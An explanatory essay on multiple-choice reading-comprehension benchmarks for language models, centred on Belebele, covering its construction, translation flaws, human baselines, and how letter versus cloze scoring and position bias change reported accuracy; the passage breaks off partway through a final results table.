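# Multiple-choice reading-comprehension benchmarks for language models: do they measure reading or surface heuristics?

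## What do multiple-choice reading-comprehension benchmarks ask of a model?

A multiple-choice reading-comprehension benchmark tests a language model much as a school reading exam tests a student. The model gets a short text (the passage), a question about it and a few possible answers (the options), only one of which is right. The wrong options are called distractors. Researchers report accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly, and use it to rank models, track progress from year to year and, where a benchmark exists in several languages, find out which languages a model can read. They disagree about how much to trust this figure, since a model can sometimes find the right option without doing much reading.

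Belebele tests reading comprehension in 122 language variants, using the same 900 four-option questions in each (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2023, *The BELEBELE Benchmark*).

One of their passages explains that insects were the first animals to fly, that flying helped them escape enemies and find food and mates, and that most of them can fold their wings back along the body, which gives them more small places to hide. The question asks what an insect's ability to fold its wings back increases, and the options are food supply, hiding spaces, finding mates and flight speed. The answer is hiding spaces, but the passage also mentions food, mates and flying, so spotting a familiar word is not enough to choose correctly. The benchmark makers say a reader has to understand three sentences to rule out the wrong options with confidence.

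### Kinds of model, kinds of test

A language model learns from a very large amount of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, comes next. A model that has learned only this is a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers turn a base model into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on requests and suitable replies. Chatbots are instruction-tuned models.

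A prompt is the text a tester gives a model. A zero-shot prompt contains the task with no solved examples, while a few-shot prompt includes a few. These examples help a base model mainly by making an answer the natural continuation of the text. Prompting doesn't change the model, but fine-tuning adjusts its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, using many examples of the task before the test.

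Bandarkar and colleagues used all three. They gave base models (Llama 1 and Llama 2 from Meta, and Falcon) five solved examples, always in English, even when the test question was in Khmer or Zulu. They gave instruction-tuned models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, English instructions and no examples. They fine-tuned smaller multilingual models, which learn by filling in blanked-out words, on about 67,500 English questions from six older datasets. A gap between two of their scores can therefore come from the models, the amount of help each one had, or both.

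Random guessing on four options is right 25% of the time, or on about 225 of Belebele's 900 questions. The Belebele paper mentions in a footnote that this floor applies only to a system that has to choose one of the four options. An instruction-tuned model writes its reply freely, and it can score below 25% if the scoring program requires an exact match and counts replies in the wrong form as errors.

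### From children's stories to English exams

In *Deep Read* (1999), Hirschman, Light and colleagues argued for testing machines with children's reading tests. They argued that these tests are "found" material, since the questions, scoring rules and pupils' results already exist, and that they come in graded levels of difficulty. Their program treated each sentence as an unordered bag of words and picked the sentence in the story that shared the most words with the question. With minor changes, it scored 45% on a small multiple-choice set.

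Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) built *MCTest*, the first sizeable multiple-choice reading-comprehension set made specifically for machines. They wanted questions that a computer could mark objectively, unlike essays, but that could still test understanding of things like cause and effect. They paid crowd workers to write short children's stories with four questions each, using a vocabulary of roughly 8,000 words that a seven-year-old probably knows. The stories had to be fiction so that a system could not look up the answers elsewhere. At least two of the four questions had to draw on more than one sentence.

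MCTest also restricts the answer choices in its main set. If a question asks for the dog's name and only one of the four names offered occurs in the story, nobody needs to read the story to answer. So either the right answer must not appear in the text (it might be a total that the reader has to add up), or at least two of the wrong answers must appear there as well. The main set has 500 stories and 2,000 questions and cost about four dollars a story. A program that only matched words got about 58% right, against about 97% for human raters.

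Two thousand questions were too few to train the neural networks of the time, so Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) built *RACE* from English exams that Chinese teachers write for pupils aged 12 to 18. They collected about 520,000 questions from three public websites and kept 97,687, on 27,933 passages, after removing duplicates, questions that relied on pictures or underlining, and questions without exactly four options. The teachers wrote the answer options in their own words, whereas earlier large datasets usually used names or fragments copied from the text. This allowed for questions about the main idea of a passage or the author's attitude. The best model that Lai and colleagues tried scored 44%.

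RACE also supplied more than half of the English questions that Bandarkar and colleagues used to fine-tune their smaller models for Belebele.

### Why the format spread

Besides multiple choice, *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner et al., 2022) lists three formats for reading-comprehension tests: the model marks a stretch of the passage as the answer, fills in a missing word, or writes an answer freely. A free answer needs a judge. A marked stretch may overlap only partly with the expected one, so the tester has to decide how much credit to give. In a multiple-choice test, the tester only has to compare the model's choice with the key.

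Bandarkar and colleagues had a further reason to use multiple choice, because their benchmark covers many languages. They judged that this format would allow the fairest comparison across languages. Marking a stretch of text as the answer is sensitive to how each language changes the forms of words, since a noun copied out of a sentence may have the wrong ending for an answer. They also considered yes-or-no questions, but decided that a model could too easily answer those from what it already knew about the world.

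*Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on an Arabic-centred language model, describes training the model on about 111,000 multiple-choice questions over long Arabic documents. The developers chose the format because it "makes every answer checkable", much the same reason Richardson and colleagues gave in 2013.

### How Belebele came about

Belebele takes its passages from FLORES-200, a collection of English passages that professional translators had already put into about 200 languages to test machine translation. The passages come from Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage, volunteer-written sites for news, children's books and travel guides. Belebele uses 488 of them, with an average length of 79 words, or about four sentences, which is roughly a quarter of the length of a RACE passage. Most have two questions and the rest have one.

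A language-services company supplied the people who wrote the questions, in English. The work went through five rounds, with feedback in both directions each time. Bandarkar and colleagues explained to the writers how machine-learning models approach such tests differently from people, and thought that this improved the questions a good deal. Their main rules were these:

- Most of the options, ideally all, should be plausible enough that a test-taker has to read and understand the whole passage.
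- If the right answer repeats the passage word for word, some of the distractors must do so as well. Otherwise a reader could skim for the one option that occurs in the text.
- Nobody should be able to answer without having read the passage, and the passage alone should be enough.
- The question should be in the writer's own words, without whole phrases copied from the passage.
- No double negatives, no vague qualifiers such as "very", and no questions that turn on an extreme such as "the greatest".

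Belebele depends heavily on the third rule to keep models from using outside knowledge. Richardson and colleagues did this by using invented stories, but Belebele's passages are about real places, events and animals, and they are on public websites, so a model may have seen the facts before. Only the wording of the question and the choice of options can prevent it from answering from memory. To enforce the rules, the Belebele team read samples by hand and ran statistical checks for giveaway patterns, which removed about a fifth of the questions in the last round.

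People then translated the questions and options from English, and a second person proofread each translation. The wording of the questions had to fit the translated FLORES-200 passages, which were already public. If the Hungarian passage has "Jesus", for example, the Hungarian question must too, although the usual Hungarian form is "Jézus". The 122 variants cover 115 languages because some languages appear in two scripts, such as Hindi in its own script and in Latin letters.

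The 900 questions are the same in every language, so that a score in Zulu can be compared directly with a score in French. That comparison depends on the quality of the translations. Bandarkar and colleagues wrote that they had used no machine translation and relied solely on experts fluent in both languages, and they repeated this when they presented the work at the main computational linguistics conference in August 2024. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) doubt this for at least one language, Icelandic. Three of them, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics, rated 90 of the Icelandic questions and found surprisingly few without flaws. In one question, the options are all countries or similar political entities and the right answer is Turkey, but the Icelandic version uses *kalkúnn*, the word for the bird.

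A fluent translator would not make that mistake, and Ingimundarson and colleagues conclude that the translators probably used machine translation for part of the work. Their sample is small and covers only one of 115 languages. They also did not measure how much the flaws affect a model's score, and a clumsy sentence may still be clear enough to answer. But Icelandic is not the most obscure language in the benchmark, so other translations probably have similar problems. The Belebele paper warns that translation may change the task, so scores in other languages may not be strictly comparable with English ones.

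### How well people do

Four of Belebele's creators each answered about 30 randomly chosen English questions blind. They averaged 97.6%, or about three mistakes in about 120 questions, and calculated a 95% confidence interval of 93.1% to 99.5% for the full set of 900.

This is decent evidence that the English questions have clear right answers that a careful reader can find. It is weaker evidence about people in general, because the four participants were researchers who had worked on the benchmark and knew what kind of trap to expect. The paper also states that people fluent in any of the target languages can answer the questions if they read with focus, but the experiment covers only English. It therefore provides no human score to compare with a model's score in other languages, such as Khmer or Icelandic.

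Human scores depend heavily on who takes the test. On a sample of RACE questions, crowd workers scored 73.3% overall and only 69.4% on those from high-school exams. The 94.5% that Lai and colleagues call the human ceiling is the share of sampled questions that they themselves judged to be unambiguous and to have a correct answer. The 97% for MCTest comes from crowd workers, but only after Richardson and colleagues had removed every rater who scored below 80%.

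In 2023, every model that Bandarkar and colleagues tested on English scored well below their figure for human readers. But in *Bridging the Gap* (2024), a study of African languages, GPT-4 scored 96.1% on the English questions without being given any examples, which is within the interval for human readers.

### Comprehension, reasoning and heuristics

A model that picks "hiding spaces" for the insect question may have understood the text. To do that, it would have to work out that "this" in "this gives them" refers to folding the wings, and that "places to hide" and "hiding spaces" mean the same thing.

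The model may also have reasoned, combining several pieces of information to reach a conclusion that the passage does not state. The insect question requires little reasoning, but a question in RACE requires more. The passage gives a park's opening hours as 8 am to 5 pm, and the reader has to work out how many hours the park is open. The options run from eight to eleven, and the correct answer, nine, does not appear in the text.

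The model may instead have used a surface heuristic, a rule that picks an option from superficial features such as shared words or length. Ho and colleagues use "shortcut" for the statistical correlations in the data that make this possible, letting a model do well without learning everything the task should teach it. One such rule is to take the option whose words are closest in the passage to the words of the question. Here the rule would wrongly choose finding mates, because "mates" is 12 words before "fold" in the passage and "hide" is 17 words after it. On a less carefully written question, the same rule would pick the right answer, and the model's accuracy would look the same as that of a model that had read the text.

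*Jais 3* used another model to write out reasoning for each of its long-document questions. *Jais 3* kept a response only if the reasoning supported the right answer with evidence from the text, and discarded it if the reasoning relied on "test-taking heuristics such as preferring the longest option".

Bandarkar and colleagues tried to avoid questions that need multi-hop reasoning, which chains separate facts together, or commonsense reasoning, which draws on everyday knowledge outside the text. They wanted the questions to distinguish models only by how well they understand language. This seems the right choice for a benchmark in 122 language variants, because if a model fails a logic puzzle in Tigrinya, the tester cannot tell whether the language or the logic caused the failure.

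The line between comprehension and reasoning is less clear than that decision suggests. Lai and colleagues had crowd workers sort 500 RACE questions by what answering them required. In 15.8% the wording of the question matched the passage exactly, and in 19.2% the question paraphrased a single sentence. Another 33.4% needed an inference from one sentence and 25.8% an inference across several, while the remaining 5.8% were ambiguous or had no answer in the text. Counting the two inference groups together, they say that 59.2% of RACE requires reasoning. By their definitions the insect question would probably count as multi-sentence reasoning, since the wings are in one sentence and the hiding places in the next, but Belebele classes it as comprehension.

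Some Belebele questions even require several steps, though each step is easy. The second question on the insect passage asks which of four things the passage does *not* mention as affected by flying: reproduction, life span, food gathering or efficiency. A reader has to check each option against the text, notice that finding mates has to do with reproduction, and choose the one left over, life span.

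Whether Belebele measures reasoning depends partly on what counts as reasoning. Its questions require short inferences within a passage of about four sentences, but not a long chain of inferences, so a high score is poor evidence that a model could manage one. A low score is also poor evidence of weak reasoning, because the model may not understand the language well. The parallel design helps distinguish these explanations because the inferences are the same in all 122 language variants. If a model answers a question correctly in English but misses it in Tigrinya, the likely cause is its grasp of Tigrinya or the translation.

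Adding harder questions would not automatically have produced a test of reasoning either. The classes in RACE describe what a human reader needs to do to answer a question, and a model may answer it in another way. Ho and colleagues describe two experiments on questions that were supposed to require at least two paragraphs. In both, researchers built models that could not connect information across the paragraphs, and the models still answered a large portion of the questions correctly.

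## How is a model's answer scored, and how can the scoring method alone produce a chance-level result?

To tell whether a model read the passage or used a heuristic, testers first need to know which option it picked. A language model produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and testers have to turn those probabilities into a choice. They can do this in several ways, which can give very different scores. On one benchmark discussed below, the same 22 models average 71% under one method and 34% under another, where guessing would give 25%.

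### Reading off a choice

In letter scoring, the prompt lists the options under letters and stops where the answer should come. The tester looks at the probability of each of the four letters as the next token, ignores all other tokens and takes the highest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} P(\ell \mid x)$$

Here x is the whole prompt, P(ℓ | x) is the probability the model gives to the letter ℓ after x, and "arg max" means the letter with the highest probability.

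Bandarkar and colleagues scored base models on Belebele in this way. Their template puts "P:" before the passage, "Q:" before the question and "A:" to "D:" before the options, and it ends with "Answer:". The five solved examples use the same layout with the right letter filled in, and each score is an average over three runs. "Q:" and "A:" usually stand for question and answer, so a model new to the layout could mistake the first option for the answer. The solved examples presumably prevent this, but a zero-shot prompt with the same layout doesn't include any.

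Letter scoring always produces an answer because the tester counts the most probable of the four letters, even if the model puts 99.9% of its probability on tokens that are not letters. A base model therefore gets a score even if it does not process the prompt as a test.

Cloze scoring leaves the list of options out of the prompt. The tester appends each option's text to the passage and question in turn, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of its tokens:

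$$s_i = \sum_{j} \ln P(a_i^{\,j} \mid x,\, a_i^{<j})$$

In this formula, a_i^j is the j-th token of option i, and a_i^{<j} is the tokens of that option before it. The model's answer is the option with the highest sum. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing base models, traces the method to OpenAI's 2020 evaluation of GPT-3, which got much better results from it than from lettered options. That makes sense for base models, which only continue text.

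The plain sum favours short options, because every extra token multiplies the probability by another number below one. Testers have three common corrections. They divide the sum by the number of tokens in the option, or by the number of characters, or they compare the option's probability after the question with its probability after a bare "Answer:" and no question:

$$\text{PMI}_i = \ln \frac{P(a_i \mid q)}{P(a_i \mid u)}, \qquad u = \text{“Answer:”}$$

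Pointwise mutual information (PMI) here measures how much more likely the question makes an option. It helps when the right answer is an unusual phrase, such as Gu and colleagues' example of "Whirlpool bath", which a model is less likely to write than "Bathtub" whatever the question.

None of these corrections is neutral. On yes-or-no questions, dividing by the number of characters gives "yes" a small advantage because it has one more letter than "no". When Gu and colleagues tried the plain sum and all three corrections on 15 base models, the best choice depended on the benchmark. Dividing by characters was best for every model on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most likely continuation of a short scene, and PMI was best for every model on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions.

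Cloze scoring also fails on any option that refers to the others, such as "none of the above". Some of Belebele's questions have a milder form of this problem. The second insect question asks which of four things the passage does not mention, but a cloze prompt does not list the four. The passage is short and leaves many things unmentioned, and the words it does mention are probably more likely continuations, so cloze scoring may favour the wrong options here.

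*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes a hybrid format in which the prompt lists the options without letters and the tester scores the full text of each one. This lets the model compare the options without having to use labels.

The remaining method is to let the model write a reply and have a program look for the answer in it. Bandarkar and colleagues did this with instruction-tuned models, asking in English for a single letter and accepting small variations such as "(A)" for "A".

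Parsing a model's reply can also work without answer letters. Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, ran Belebele in 44 languages on base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3. They were studying how closely each language is tied to English inside a model, so they avoided English in the prompt, even in field names. The model saw three solved examples, with the parts separated only by line breaks (or by changes of speaker, for the chat versions), and then had to write out one of the options. They cut the reply off once it was long enough to tell the four options apart, and counted it as correct if it matched the beginning of the right option. Several models averaged above 80%, so capable models can manage without letters. But a model that gives the right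 answer in its own words is marked wrong.

### One question, five verdicts

This table uses the insect question again, where the right answer is "hiding spaces." The numbers, including each option's token count, are made up.

| Option | Probability of its letter | Probability of its text after the question | Log of that probability | Log per token | Probability of its text after a bare "Answer:" | PMI |
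|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. food supply | **0.30** | 0.020 | −3.91 | −1.96 (2 tokens) | 0.0004 | 3.91 |
| B. hiding spaces | 0.24 | 0.010 | −4.61 | **−1.15** (4 tokens) | 0.00002 | 6.21 |
| C. finding mates | 0.20 | 0.008 | −4.83 | −1.61 (3 tokens) | 0.00001 | **6.68** |
| D. flight speed | 0.06 | 0.030 | **−3.51** | −1.75 (2 tokens) | 0.0005 | 4.09 |

Letter scoring gives "food supply", the plain cloze sum gives "flight speed", the sum per token gives "hiding spaces", and PMI gives "finding mates". If the same model replies freely with "They can fit into smaller gaps", a program that looks for a letter marks it wrong, although a teacher would probably accept it.

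Only one of the five methods marks the model correct, mainly because "hiding spaces" has four tokens. Dividing by characters would select flight speed again, since the four options have almost the same number of letters. The example is designed to make the methods disagree as much as possible, but it only requires a model that is unsure. The scoring method determines the answer when the model is nearly indifferent between the options, but the corrections are too small to matter when it strongly favours one.

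### Matching the answer to its letter

Under letter scoring, the model has to recognise that "hiding spaces" fits the passage, match that phrase to the letter B, and give B a higher probability than A, C or D. Cloze scoring tests only whether the phrase fits. So a model can strongly favour the text "hiding spaces" and still spread its probability almost evenly over the four letters, or favour certain letters regardless of the question. Researchers call the ability to connect an answer with its letter symbol binding.

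To test the effect of the lettered format on its own, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, made a task that requires no knowledge and hardly any reading. For example, a prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists yellow and three other colours as lettered options. When they asked for the colour without listing any options, every model got all 105 test questions right. Any mistake on the lettered version must therefore come from the format.

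Each question appeared in twelve forms, with the right answer in each of the four positions and with three sets of labels (A to D, 1 to 4, and the arbitrary letters Q, Z, R and X). Many of the models were perfect or nearly so on the colour questions but did much worse on HellaSwag and on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Those models' errors on the real benchmarks were therefore not a failure of symbol binding, the ability to match an answer to its label. Some weaker models failed on the colour questions too, so their low scores elsewhere may partly reflect trouble with the answer format.

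Saved copies of Olmo 7B from different points in its training show how suddenly the skill can appear. Between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, its accuracy on the colour task rose from near chance to near 100%. It could still do poorly on harder benchmarks afterwards, so the change was in how it handled lettered lists. A tester who ran only a lettered benchmark at step 80,000 would have seen a score near 25% and learned very little about what the model knew.

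Wiegreffe and colleagues also looked for where in the models the letter gets chosen. They ran the same question twice, once with the right answer at A and once at B, then copied the model's internal state at one layer from the second run into the first and checked whether the answer switched. In the instruction-tuned Olmo 7B, which has 32 layers, the switch came at layer 24 and was due to a single attention head, a component that carries information from one place in the text to another. Later layers mostly raised the score of the letter already chosen, again through a few heads. When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, the model first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and moved to the right labels only at layer 29.

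This work covers only models with at most 8 billion parameters, and its copying experiment uses only questions the model answered correctly, so it explains success better than failure. But the comparison of training stages hints at how models fail. In early training checkpoints of Olmo, the scores of the four letters were very close, and the gaps widened with further training. When the gaps are that small, even a slight bias toward one letter can determine the answer.

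### Models that always say A

A model with such a habit has a position bias. If it always picks A, its score is the share of questions whose right answer is A, which is 25% if the test makers have balanced the letters. That is the score expected from random guessing, even though the model isn't guessing.

This happens with real models. In *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) first measured how likely five models were to choose each letter when the prompt had no question and every option was the word "choice". They averaged the results over all 24 orders of the letters, and all five models leaned towards A. The researchers then ran MMLU with letter scoring and no solved examples. GPT-2, a small, old OpenAI model, got nearly every question right when the answer was A and almost none right otherwise. Its overall score was 23.1%, the same as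 the average share of questions in an MMLU subject whose answer is A.

To expose this, Moore and colleagues made four versions of MMLU with the same questions, each with one letter that is never the right answer. GPT-2 scored 0.7% when A was never right and about 33% on each of the other three versions. The bias was milder in Mistral but still large. Mistral scored 39.3% on the original, 27.3% when A was never right and 51.2% when D was never right. The effect was small in the two Llama models. The study used no solved examples and no model above roughly 10 billion parameters, and Moore and colleagues say the bias may shrink with solved examples or larger models.

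They also tried to avoid scoring the answer letters by measuring the probability of one fixed word, "best", after the phrases "answer choice A is the", "answer choice B is the" and so on. This weakened the link between bias and accuracy in most models, but it also lowered scores sharply. Llama 3 fell from 57.4% to 34.1% on MMLU.

If a model always answers A, its score on Belebele depends on how often A is the correct answer. Bandarkar and colleagues list six statistical checks for patterns that give away the answer. These compare the word overlap and length of right and wrong options, but none tests the position of the right answer. Such a model would get 225 questions right if the key is balanced, but that balance is an assumption until someone counts the letters, which is easy because the dataset is public. The sample passage that Bandarkar and colleagues print in four languages has its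 options in the same order each time. If the order is the same throughout the dataset, a model that always picks one letter would get the same score in all 122 language variants, so identical scores across the variants would be grounds for suspicion.

A tester can also reorder the options. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, did this with eight instruction-tuned models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. One of their tests, HaluEval, asks the model to choose between a correct answer and an invented one, and its published version always lists the correct answer first. The smallest model, SmolLM2-135M, nearly always chose the first option, so it scored 97.5% in the published order and 0.5% with the options reversed. TinyLlama favoured the second option and scored 18.8% and 80.2%. Averaged over both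 orders, the two models scored 49.0% and 49.5%, about chance for two options.

### Scores below chance

When a program extracts the answer from a model's free-form reply, the model can score below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Replies the program can't parse count as wrong, so the score is the share of replies it can parse multiplied by the accuracy among those. A model that picks letters at random but gives 40% of its replies in a format the program doesn't recognise will score 0.6 × 0.25, or 15%, on average.

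A model that answers well above chance can still score at chance if unreadable replies are marked wrong. If 60% of its replies are readable and 40% of those are right, it scores 24%, about the same as guessing on four-option questions. This is one reason to read some of the raw replies before concluding anything from a low score.

Bandarkar and colleagues machine-translated the English instructions for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat into the language of the test, but kept the answer letters A to D and used the same program to read the replies. Accuracy fell below random guessing in about 25 languages. On average, over the languages they compared, it fell from 44.9% to 38.7%.

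Their explanation is that the model did not understand the translated instructions, and it already scored low in most of these languages. That is plausible. A model that answered every question with a random letter should score about 25%, so a drop below that in so many languages suggests that many replies contained no usable letter. The passages, questions and options had not changed, so the lost points are not evidence of how well the model reads these languages. The translated instructions did help where the model was already strong, raising the share of languages in which it reached 70% from 3.4% to 7.9%.

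### Letters against cloze

Three studies have run both methods on the same models and questions. In the oldest, from 2024, Gu and colleagues gave 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters five solved examples each, hand-picked so that no letter dominated among the correct answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the eight weakest models scored close to chance with letters but above it with cloze scoring. Llama 3 70B did better with letters, scoring 93.7%, compared with 69.0% under cloze scoring.

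Each method therefore gives misleading scores for some models. On ARC-Challenge, a public leaderboard that used cloze scoring gave almost the same score to Llama 2 13B (59.4%) and the newer Llama 3 8B (60.2%). Meta used letter scoring with the same number of solved examples and reported 67.6% and 78.6%.

Gu and colleagues also followed one model, another version of Olmo 7B, through its training on MMLU. Its letter score stayed at chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze score was already rising. The letter score then overtook the cloze score, which levelled off. They recommend running both methods and reporting the higher score. This is practical, but it gives every model two attempts, so a weak model may score slightly above chance just because the better of two noisy results is reported.

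Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, repeated the comparison on newer models, 22 in all from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families. These are their average scores without solved examples, next to the score that guessing would give:

| Benchmark | Task | Chance | Letters | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | school science | 25% | 89.1% | 62.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | harder school science | 25% | 77.8% | 41.5% |
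| MMLU | exams in 57 subjects | 25% | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| OpenBookQA | school science | 25% | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | 20% | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| HellaSwag | continue a scene | 25% | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA | choose a way to do a practical task | 50% | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande | fill in a blank | 50% | 58.1% | 65.6% |

Letter scoring gives higher accuracy when the item contains a real question, especially one that begins "Which of the following", because the model then needs to compare the options. Cloze scoring gives higher accuracy when the right option continues the text. The HellaSwag row shows that the scoring method alone can produce a near-chance result. The models found the right continuation about 71% of the time with cloze scoring, but were within ten points of guessing with letter scoring.

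Solved examples narrow the gap, mostly by raising the score of whichever method suits the task less, but that method often still scored lower even with ten examples. The number of examples probably explains why the two studies disagree over PIQA. The strongest model in the 2024 study had five examples and did better with letters, while the 22 models in the other study had none.

Lee and colleagues then chose the method separately for each question. When they chose by hand-written grammatical rules, scores fell on nearly every benchmark, by 17 points on average on OpenBookQA. When they trained a small classifier on which method had worked for the model itself, scores rose by as much as 28 points. I would not put much weight on the size of these gains, since the classifier receives the index of the correct answer along with the question and can pick the method likely to select that answer.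 With this help, Qwen3 0.6B reached 81.2% on WinoGrande, ahead of the far larger Qwen3 8B at 71.3%. The table is sounder evidence because it does not depend on the classifier.

Model size still matters among current small models. Abbas and colleagues scored their eight models on 1,000 ARC-Easy questions, where the larger study found a clear advantage for letters. Four did better with letters, but SmolLM2-135M, SmolLM2-360M and TinyLlama fell to chance. The two methods also differed sharply on a test that resembles reading comprehension. Its ambiguous questions give a short text that doesn't contain the answer, so the right choice is "unknown". Llama 3.2 1B chose it 0.6% of the time under cloze scoring and 47.8% of the time with letters. "Unknown" is a sensible choice only for a reader who sees the other options, so this may be the same weakness that cloze scoring has with "none of the above".

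The study mainly examined quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it fits on smaller machines, and found that cloze scoring and letter scoring often led to different conclusions about its effect. For SmolLM2-1.7B on HaluEval, compressing the weights to 4 bits raised accuracy by 9.8 points under per-token cloze scoring and by 0.8 points under summed cloze scoring, but lowered it by 13.6 points under letter scoring. Averaging the letter results over both orders of the options reduced the fall to 7.3 points. Across all 64 comparisons, the changes measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.10, whereas noise alone would have limited it to about 0.77. Testing every rotation of the options hardly improved the agreement, so position bias accounts for only part of the disagreement.

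None of the three studies includes Belebele. Most of its questions are the kind that favours letter scoring, so that method is reasonable for a model that has learned the format. It is a poor choice for a small base model given no solved examples. If such a model scores near 25%, it needs a second test, either cloze scoring or something like the colour task, before anyone treats the score as a finding about reading.

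## How do models score on Belebele with and without examples or tuning?

Bandarkar and colleagues published Belebele in 2023 with scores for base models given five examples, instruction-tuned models given only instructions, and three small fine-tuned models. The small models had already learned from text in about 100 languages. Bandarkar and colleagues tuned them in two ways, either on English questions alone or on machine translations of those questions into all the test languages. The table gives each model's accuracy in English, its average accuracy over the 122 variants, and the share of variants in which it scored at least 50%.

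| Model | Parameters | Help | English | Average of 122 | Variants at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 7 billion | five examples | 37.3% | 27.7% | 0% |
| Llama 1 | 13 billion | five examples | 53.3% | 30.4% | 0.8% |
| Llama 1 | 30 billion | five examples | 73.1% | 36.2% | 18.0% |
| Llama 1 | 65 billion | five examples | 82.5% | 40.9% | 25.4% |
| Falcon | 40 billion | five examples | 77.2% | 37.3% | 16.4% |
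| Llama 2 | 70 billion | five examples | 90.9% | 48.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-2-chat | 7 billion | instructions | 58.6% | 34.4% | 4.1% |
| Llama-2-chat | 70 billion | instructions | 78.8% | 41.5% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | undisclosed | instructions | 87.7% | 51.1% | 44.2% |
| XLM-R | 0.55 billion | tuned on English | 76.2% | 54.0% | 64.8% |
| XLM-V | 1.2 billion | tuned on English | 76.2% | 55.6% | 69.7% |
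| InfoXLM | 0.55 billion | tuned on English | 79.3% | 56.2% | 67.2% |
| XLM-R | 0.55 billion | tuned on translations | 78.7% | 58.9% | 69.7% |
| XLM-V | 1.2 billion | tuned on translations | 77.8% | 60.2% | 76.2% |
| InfoXLM | 0.55 billion | tuned on translations | 81.2% | 60.0% | 70.5% |

The table is still the widest comparison of its kind, though its models are all long out of date. Llama 2 70B has more than fifty times as many parameters as XLM-V. It scored 13 points higher in English but 12 points lower on average across all languages. Nearly 90% of Llama 2's training text was English, whereas the makers of the three small models deliberately reduced the share of text from large languages and increased the share from small ones.

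Bandarkar and colleagues did not test any base model without examples, so their results cannot show how much the five examples helped. With those examples, Llama 1 7B scored only 37.3% in English and averaged 27.6% in the other languages, less than three points above guessing. The larger Llama 1 models, given the same examples and scored the same way, did much better in English, but their average in the other languages rose far less. Llama 1 13B reached 50% only in English.

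GPT-3.5 Turbo's 51.1% average excludes Shan and Odia, because the model's interface returned errors for text in those languages. Counting each as 25% would lower the average to 50.6%. The table leaves out BLOOMZ, a multilingual model that scored 79.6% in English and 43.2% on average, because it was trained to translate using FLORES-200, the source of Belebele's passages.

### Examples and instruction tuning

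None of the main sets of Belebele scores includes the same model with and without solved examples, which would be the cleanest test of their effect. The 2023 base models always had five examples, Al Ali and colleagues always gave three, and the largest evaluation of 2026, described below, used none. On other benchmarks, Lee and colleagues found that examples mostly help whichever scoring method suits the task less. Five examples can show a model the layout and the four answer letters, but the scores of Llama 1 7B suggest that this does little for a model that reads poorly.

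Llama 2 70B offers the closest comparison of base and instruction-tuned models, since Meta released it in both forms. The base version with five examples beat the chat version with none by 12 points in English and by 20 in Indonesian (81.4% against 61.3%). In languages where the base version was at chance, the chat version scored higher, with 31.3% against 24.1% in Burmese, 33.1% against 26.3% in Punjabi and 33.4% against 25.2% in Sinhala.

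These runs differ in the instruction tuning, the examples and the method of reading off the answer. The method of reading off the answer probably does not explain why the chat version scored higher in Burmese, since that version had to write its answer freely and unreadable replies count as wrong.

Restricting the allowed answers makes almost no difference for recent chat models. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) tested two open chat models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, on Belebele and 36 other datasets, with letter scoring and no examples. Before other answers were discarded, the models gave valid answers a median probability of 99.7% (Qwen) and 100.0% (Gemma), and at least 93% on 99% of questions. A low score from either model therefore cannot come from failing to recognize that the reply should be one of the listed codes.

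The choice between scoring letters and scoring the text of the options still matters for such models. *XDecideBench* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) compared typed decision models with the general-purpose Qwen models they were fine-tuned from. A typed decision model returns a probability for each answer that an application allows and writes no text. It is made for jobs like sorting customer messages, and Belebele's four-option questions suit it well.

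Across 106 Belebele languages, this extra tuning raised accuracy by a median of 4.0 points for Clef, 5.5 for pplx-decider, 7.0 for Clef-flash and 11.0 for Microsoft's Decision-1. None of the four was clearly less accurate in any language than the Qwen model it started from. Each language had only about a hundred questions, so single-language results are imprecise. The vendors' statements are the only evidence of which Qwen models pplx-decider and Decision-1 started from.

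These gains are against Qwen models scored by the average probability per token of each option's text. Šuppa and Kopčan also scored the Qwen models by letters, and the difference was large. Their main measure is Brier skill, which takes in all the probabilities a model gives to the options. It is 1 if the model always puts everything on the right option, and 0 if it does no better than giving each option 25%. On Belebele it came out as follows:

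| Tuned model | Its skill | Skill of its Qwen model, scored by option text | Skill of its Qwen model, scored by letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clef | 0.701 | 0.409 | 0.678 |
| Clef-flash | 0.597 | 0.308 | 0.525 |

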